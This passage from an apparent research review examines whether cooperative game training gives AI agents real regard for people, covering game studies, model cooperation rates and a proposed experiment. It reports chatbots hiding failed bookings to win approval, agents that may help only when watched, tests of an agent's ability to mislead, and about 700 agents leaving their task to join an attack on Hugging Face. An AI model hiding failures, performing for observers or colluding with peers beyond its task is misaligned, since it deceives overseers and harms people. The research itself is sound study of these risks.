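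The persona account suggests a further reason why public goods games might teach more than reciprocity games. Suppose a model is equally ready to play a generous character and a shrewd one, and training rewards it for cooperating. With a partner who retaliates, a generous character might cooperate 95% of the time and a shrewd one 90%. A cooperative move is then hardly any evidence of generosity:

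$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 51\%$$

In a public goods game where nobody can single out a free rider, the generous character might contribute 90% of the time and the shrewd one 20%. A contribution then raises the probability of the generous character to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%. The numbers are invented, and models may not learn this way, but the example shows how the same reward for cooperation could have different effects in different games.

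On this account, rewarding a good outcome with a partner would do the least to favour a caring character, because a shrewd character would seek the same outcome. Rewarding moral choices would do more, as long as those choices sometimes mean fewer points. Rewarding traits across many subjects would do the most, since a character that is honest and fair in all of them is usually honest and fair in general. The studies broadly fit this order, but they used different models, tests and amounts of training, which could also explain it.

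The character a model picks up may depend on details that researchers don't intend. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. What carried over depended on the most salient features of the training. In a cooperative game, the partner's interests may be less salient than the score.

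### How much comes from earlier training?

If game training works by selecting a character, the model largely learned that character from its original training on human text. A small Overcooked network hasn't had that training, so it has no such characters to select from.

Some language models are also cooperative before anyone trains them on games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini stayed closer to maximising its payoff. Researchers who start with a model like GPT-4o could easily mistake its earlier habits for the result of their own training, unless they compare it with a version that didn't receive that training.

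*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of language models at three stages: after the original training on text, after learning from example answers, and after further training with preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players could see the last forty rounds, models cooperated about 54% of the time at the first stage, 13–16% at the second (depending on the payoffs), and 9–12% at the third.

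The first-stage models cooperated about half the time, as they would if they chose at random, and the rate barely changed with the payoffs. The result therefore may not show that human text makes models cooperative and that later training undoes it. Their behaviour looked less like chance in another game, where players who joined a project did well only if enough others joined too. There, they cooperated about 87% of the time. Earlier training clearly affects how models play, but a high rate of cooperation needn't reflect goodwill.

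Working with human text is also different from working with human partners. In nearly all the game experiments in this section, the models played against programs or other language models. OpenAI used data from real users in its evaluations, but its training conversations were artificial. Liao and colleagues tested their trained models with people, but only in the negotiation game the models had practised. None of these researchers trained a model with human partners and then measured how it treated people in a different task.

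## How can a caring agent be told from a skilled one?

Asking people who have played with an agent is one way to find out how it treats them, and their answers don't always match the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with an Other-Play agent and a hand-written one. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the hand-written agent.

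Some Overcooked researchers now collect such opinions too. After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" on a five-point scale. Participants found the agent with the highest game scores more adaptive, less obstructive and less frustrating than the five others. This is less surprising than the Hanabi result, because an agent that keeps blocking people usually delivers less soup. Training on the score had probably already discouraged much of the behavior that would have annoyed them.

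### Warmth and competence

Ratings are more informative when the agent can gain at the person's expense. In the game Coins, each player has a colour, and coins in both colours appear around a small room. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

McKee and colleagues trained four agents for this game in 2022. Two were selfish, and two had the 45° orientation, which gives both players' rewards equal weight. One agent of each kind also had a "trembling hand", which made it clumsy by overriding half of its chosen moves.

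In the first of three studies, 101 people each played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each of four agents, and earned 10 cents a point. After each round they rated the agent's warmth, intentions, competence and intelligence. After every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it was worse at taking their coins.

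People may say they like a partner just to be polite, so the last study had each of 301 people play one round with an agent and then choose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of its warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did.

People can therefore notice within minutes how much weight a partner gives to their interests, at least in a game where that weight affects the partner's moves. But these agents had learnt by playing with copies of themselves and were not rewarded for making a good impression. Suppose an agent's training did depend on whether people chose it again, and leaving a person's coins alone lost it 5 points but raised the chance of another round together from 40% to 80%. If that round were worth 20 points, the agent would gain 8 points on average, more than the 5 it lost. A selfish agent would then learn to leave the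 coins and would seem as warm as a prosocial one.

### Liking an agent for its controls

People can also like an agent for reasons that have little to do with its regard for them. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, built an Overcooked agent that people could adjust. In addition to the shared reward R, it earned or lost points for doing three chores itself:

$$r'_t=R(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\omega_k\,\phi_k$$

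Here φ_k is 1 when the agent does chore k. The chores are putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup and delivering it. The weight ω_k was drawn at random for each training game and shown to the agent, so it learnt to behave differently for different weights. A person could then set each chore to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage", meaning a weight of −1, 0 or 1.

People found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could direct it this way. Someone who likes plating soup can set that chore to "discourage", and the agent will tend to leave it to them. But the agent responds to the setting, and would respond the same way if someone else had chosen it. People may reasonably value being able to correct a partner whether or not the partner cares about them.

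### What ratings leave out

People who rate an agent can report only what it did while they were playing with it. They don't know how it would have treated them if helping had required it to give up more, or how it treats others. Ratings become even weaker evidence once an agent is trained on them. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to hide failed bookings because doing so earned a thumbs-up.

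Real concern can also lower a rating. For example, someone who asks only for a film may not welcome a warning about sedatives like the one OpenAI's trait-trained model gave.

### High scores where cooperation wasn't needed

Behavioural tests don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they can measure the wrong thing. Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent environments for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In a contest based on it, 23 teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios they had held back. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1 matched the best of a set of reference agents and 0 the worst.

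Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined where the points came from. They used labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario demanded, and estimated each entry's abilities from how its results varied with those demands. In a simple version of such a model, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and demand:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{demand})}}$$

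An entry with an ability of 2 succeeds 73% of the time when the demand is 1 and 27% when it is 3. The model gives a low ability to an entry that does well only where the demand is low, even if its total score is high.

The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't call for prosocial abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written rules for specific environments. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams concentrated on scenarios where cooperating brought little advantage.

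Better labels would make the contest a better test of cooperation, but it would still measure cooperative capability. The score leaves out the other players' rewards, so treating those players well could help an entry's score only if it changed how they behaved towards the entry's own agents.

### Twenty-five models in the last round

Language models can play many kinds of games, so researchers can compare what a model is able to do with what it tends to do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, the models' rates were fairly similar, between 62% and 85%. In cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus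 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

Models with similar coordination skills can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Knowing who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than knowing its size or reasoning ability, but the rate could change a lot between one developer's models. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several releases of OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

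The two ends of the range come from slightly different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per opponent in each game, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. But GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even right after its opponent had, so different opponents would hardly have raised its cooperation rate.

Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the models' prompt included this number. In the last round, an opponent can no longer punish a defection. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

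| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 and then stopped completely. Its earlier cooperation was almost certainly a means of getting opponents to cooperate.

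Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The last two columns suggest a third possibility, because they are close to tit-for-tat. If the model followed the same pattern in round 10, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, its rate would be

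$$0.59\times 0.928+0.41\times 0.045\approx 0.57$$

which matches the observed figure. A habit of reciprocity could therefore produce this result without any regard for the opponent. It would be more informative to know how often the model cooperates in the last round with an opponent that never retaliates.

Cooperating more also wasn't associated with asking for less in negotiations, though one might expect it to be if a general concern for others explained both. The battery does include the dictator game, which removes most selfish reasons for generosity. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, so even a selfish player has reason to make a fair one.

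### Regard for other AI models

Payoff tables are also a rather artificial way to study concern. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) instead gave five language models realistic work alongside other AI agents. They define welfare regard as considering, for others' own sake, whether one's behaviour helps or hurts them, which is close to a prosocial disposition.

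In one of the seven settings, a model has filled a shared queue with its computing jobs when a second agent arrives. The second agent can't run anything unless the model gives up some of its places, which puts the model's deadline at risk. In another setting, a model manages an agent whose work has received abusive comments, and can choose to comfort it.

Across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32% of the time. The ranking depended heavily on the kind of help. Grok 4.3 had the second-lowest average and almost never comforted another agent, but it gave up its place in the queue more often than any other model. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources. A test based only on kind words would have missed how often Grok gave something up.

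Cassel and colleagues also had Claude monitor conversations between agents, where it could intervene if one agent was abusing another. They told Claude how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened, and varied that number. In the three of six conversations where the number made a difference, Claude always intervened when it was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. This is what one would expect from an agent that weighs one party's interests against others'.

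Another result is harder to explain as concern for others. In a setting where Claude could share resources with a colleague, the researchers varied the colleague's name separately from the model behind it. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the name had a significant effect. Claude usually explained its choices in terms of efficiency or its own task, without mentioning the name.

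Cassel and colleagues say their tests measure only apparent regard. A model might comfort another agent because it has learnt to avoid anything that resembles distress, because people usually respond that way, or because training has made it helpful to whoever it deals with.

Even if an agent does care about other AI models, that isn't the same as caring about people, and the two could conflict. Cassel and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 700 AI agents went outside their assigned task to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that agents had joined out of a general inclination to help their peers. It isn't clear whether they cared about those peers, but people had good reason to want them to help each other less.

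### What a good test needs

An agent can have several reasons to help a person. Suppose helping costs the agent c and is worth b to the person. Adding the possible benefits to the agent, it helps when

$$\alpha b+F+A+T>c$$

F is what the agent expects to get back from the person later, A is what it gains from making a good impression on anyone watching, and T is its share of any benefit to its own team. A good test sets F, A and T to zero and c above zero. The agent then helps only if α is greater than c/b, so researchers can estimate α by varying c.

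What the agent gives up to help has to matter to it. For an Overcooked agent, this can be some of the reward it was trained to maximise. For a language model, points in a prompt may be only part of a puzzle, so a better test is probably whether it will help when that means falling behind on an assigned job, as in the queue experiment.

Researchers should remove any future reward by having the agent meet the person only once. They should also check that the agent knows it won't meet them again, since a habit learnt in repeated games can look like generosity.

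Convincing an agent that nobody is watching is harder, especially if it is a language model, which may suspect that it is being tested. The models that Cassel and colleagues studied mentioned this suspicion in less than 1% of transcripts, but a suspicion can influence a model even if the model doesn't mention it. One partial check is to tell some copies of a model that researchers will review their actions and others that nobody will. If the copies help less when they believe that nobody will look, they were helping partly to look good.

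The person should also be outside the agent's team, so that their success adds nothing to its score. The assistants that helped one person at a bystander's expense would have passed any test that included only the person they were assisting.

Even when all four conditions are met, a habit such as stepping aside could still look like care. The test therefore needs a comparison in which the agent gives up just as much by taking the same action, but the action helps nobody.

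### A decisive experiment

The experiments described so far each meet some of these conditions, but none compares different kinds of cooperative training. An experiment that did could start with identical copies of a language model, since a language model can play a cooking game and also deal with a stranger in another setting.

Researchers would train four groups of copies, two with people and two with artificial partners. In each pair of groups, one would earn the shared score for soup, and the other would earn points only for making the dish its partner wants, which is written on a card the agent can't see. All four would play the same number of games in the same kitchens. A fifth group would practise cooking alone, because Singh's results suggest that game training can change a model's choices even when the reward has no moral content.

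#### Testing for sacrifice

After training, each copy would work as a courier in a simulated building, earning points for deliveries. A person it has never met, who isn't on its team, needs someone to hold a door. Holding it saves the person the equivalent of 6 points, but the agent loses between 1 and 5 points. The person will never find out who helped, and the job ends soon afterwards.

An agent that holds the door when it loses 2 points by doing so, but refuses when it would lose 4, has an α between one third and two thirds. This scale is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how a model's points compare with a person's time, but a comparison between groups doesn't depend on it. In some trials the corridor would be empty, and an agent that still held the door open would probably have learnt a habit. Researchers could also use the label swap from Cassel and colleagues, describing the same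 stranger as a person in some trials and as a program in others.

#### Testing the ability to mislead

In another task, the agent knows which of two boxes contains a prize and earns more if a person picks the wrong one. It can send the person a message, and nobody has told it to bluff. The task measures whether the agent misleads someone for its own gain.

An agent that tells the truth here might be bad at lying. To check, researchers would also reward each copy for misleading volunteers who know it may bluff, and measure how often it succeeds and how quickly it improves. They would also measure how quickly it learns a new cooperative task, to compare how well its earlier training transfers to deception and to cooperation.

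#### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what each view predicts, compared with the copies that practised alone.

| View | Sacrifice for a stranger | Ability to mislead | Misleads when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition hypothesis | More | Could go either way | Less |
| Skill hypothesis | No change | More | No less |
| The reward matters most | More, if trained on the partner's goal | Depends on the reward | Less, if trained on the partner's goal |
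| The partner matters most | More, if trained with people | Depends on the partner | Less, if trained with people |
| Earlier training matters most | No change | No change | No change |

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the copies that practised alone hold the door 20% of the time and another group does so 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual standard, researchers need about

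$$n=\frac{7.84\,(0.2\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.7)}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx 290$$

encounters per group. They would also need to spread these over many separately trained copies and probably add more encounters, since copies trained in the same way can turn out differently. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs ended up greedy in each game, for example. Practice with people would be the most expensive part, so researchers could train all the copies with artificial partners first and bring in people only for the last stage.

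The disposition and skill hypotheses could both be partly right. If trained copies gave up more for strangers and also became better at misleading people, cooperative training would have increased both the agent's concern for people and its ability to harm them. Whether it used that ability would depend on how much it had to gain, so the box task should include both large and small prizes.

The copies trained on their partner's goal might also help anyone with a card and ignore the stranger at the door. They would then have learnt whose wishes earn points. This is quite likely, because nothing in their training rewards them for helping anyone else.
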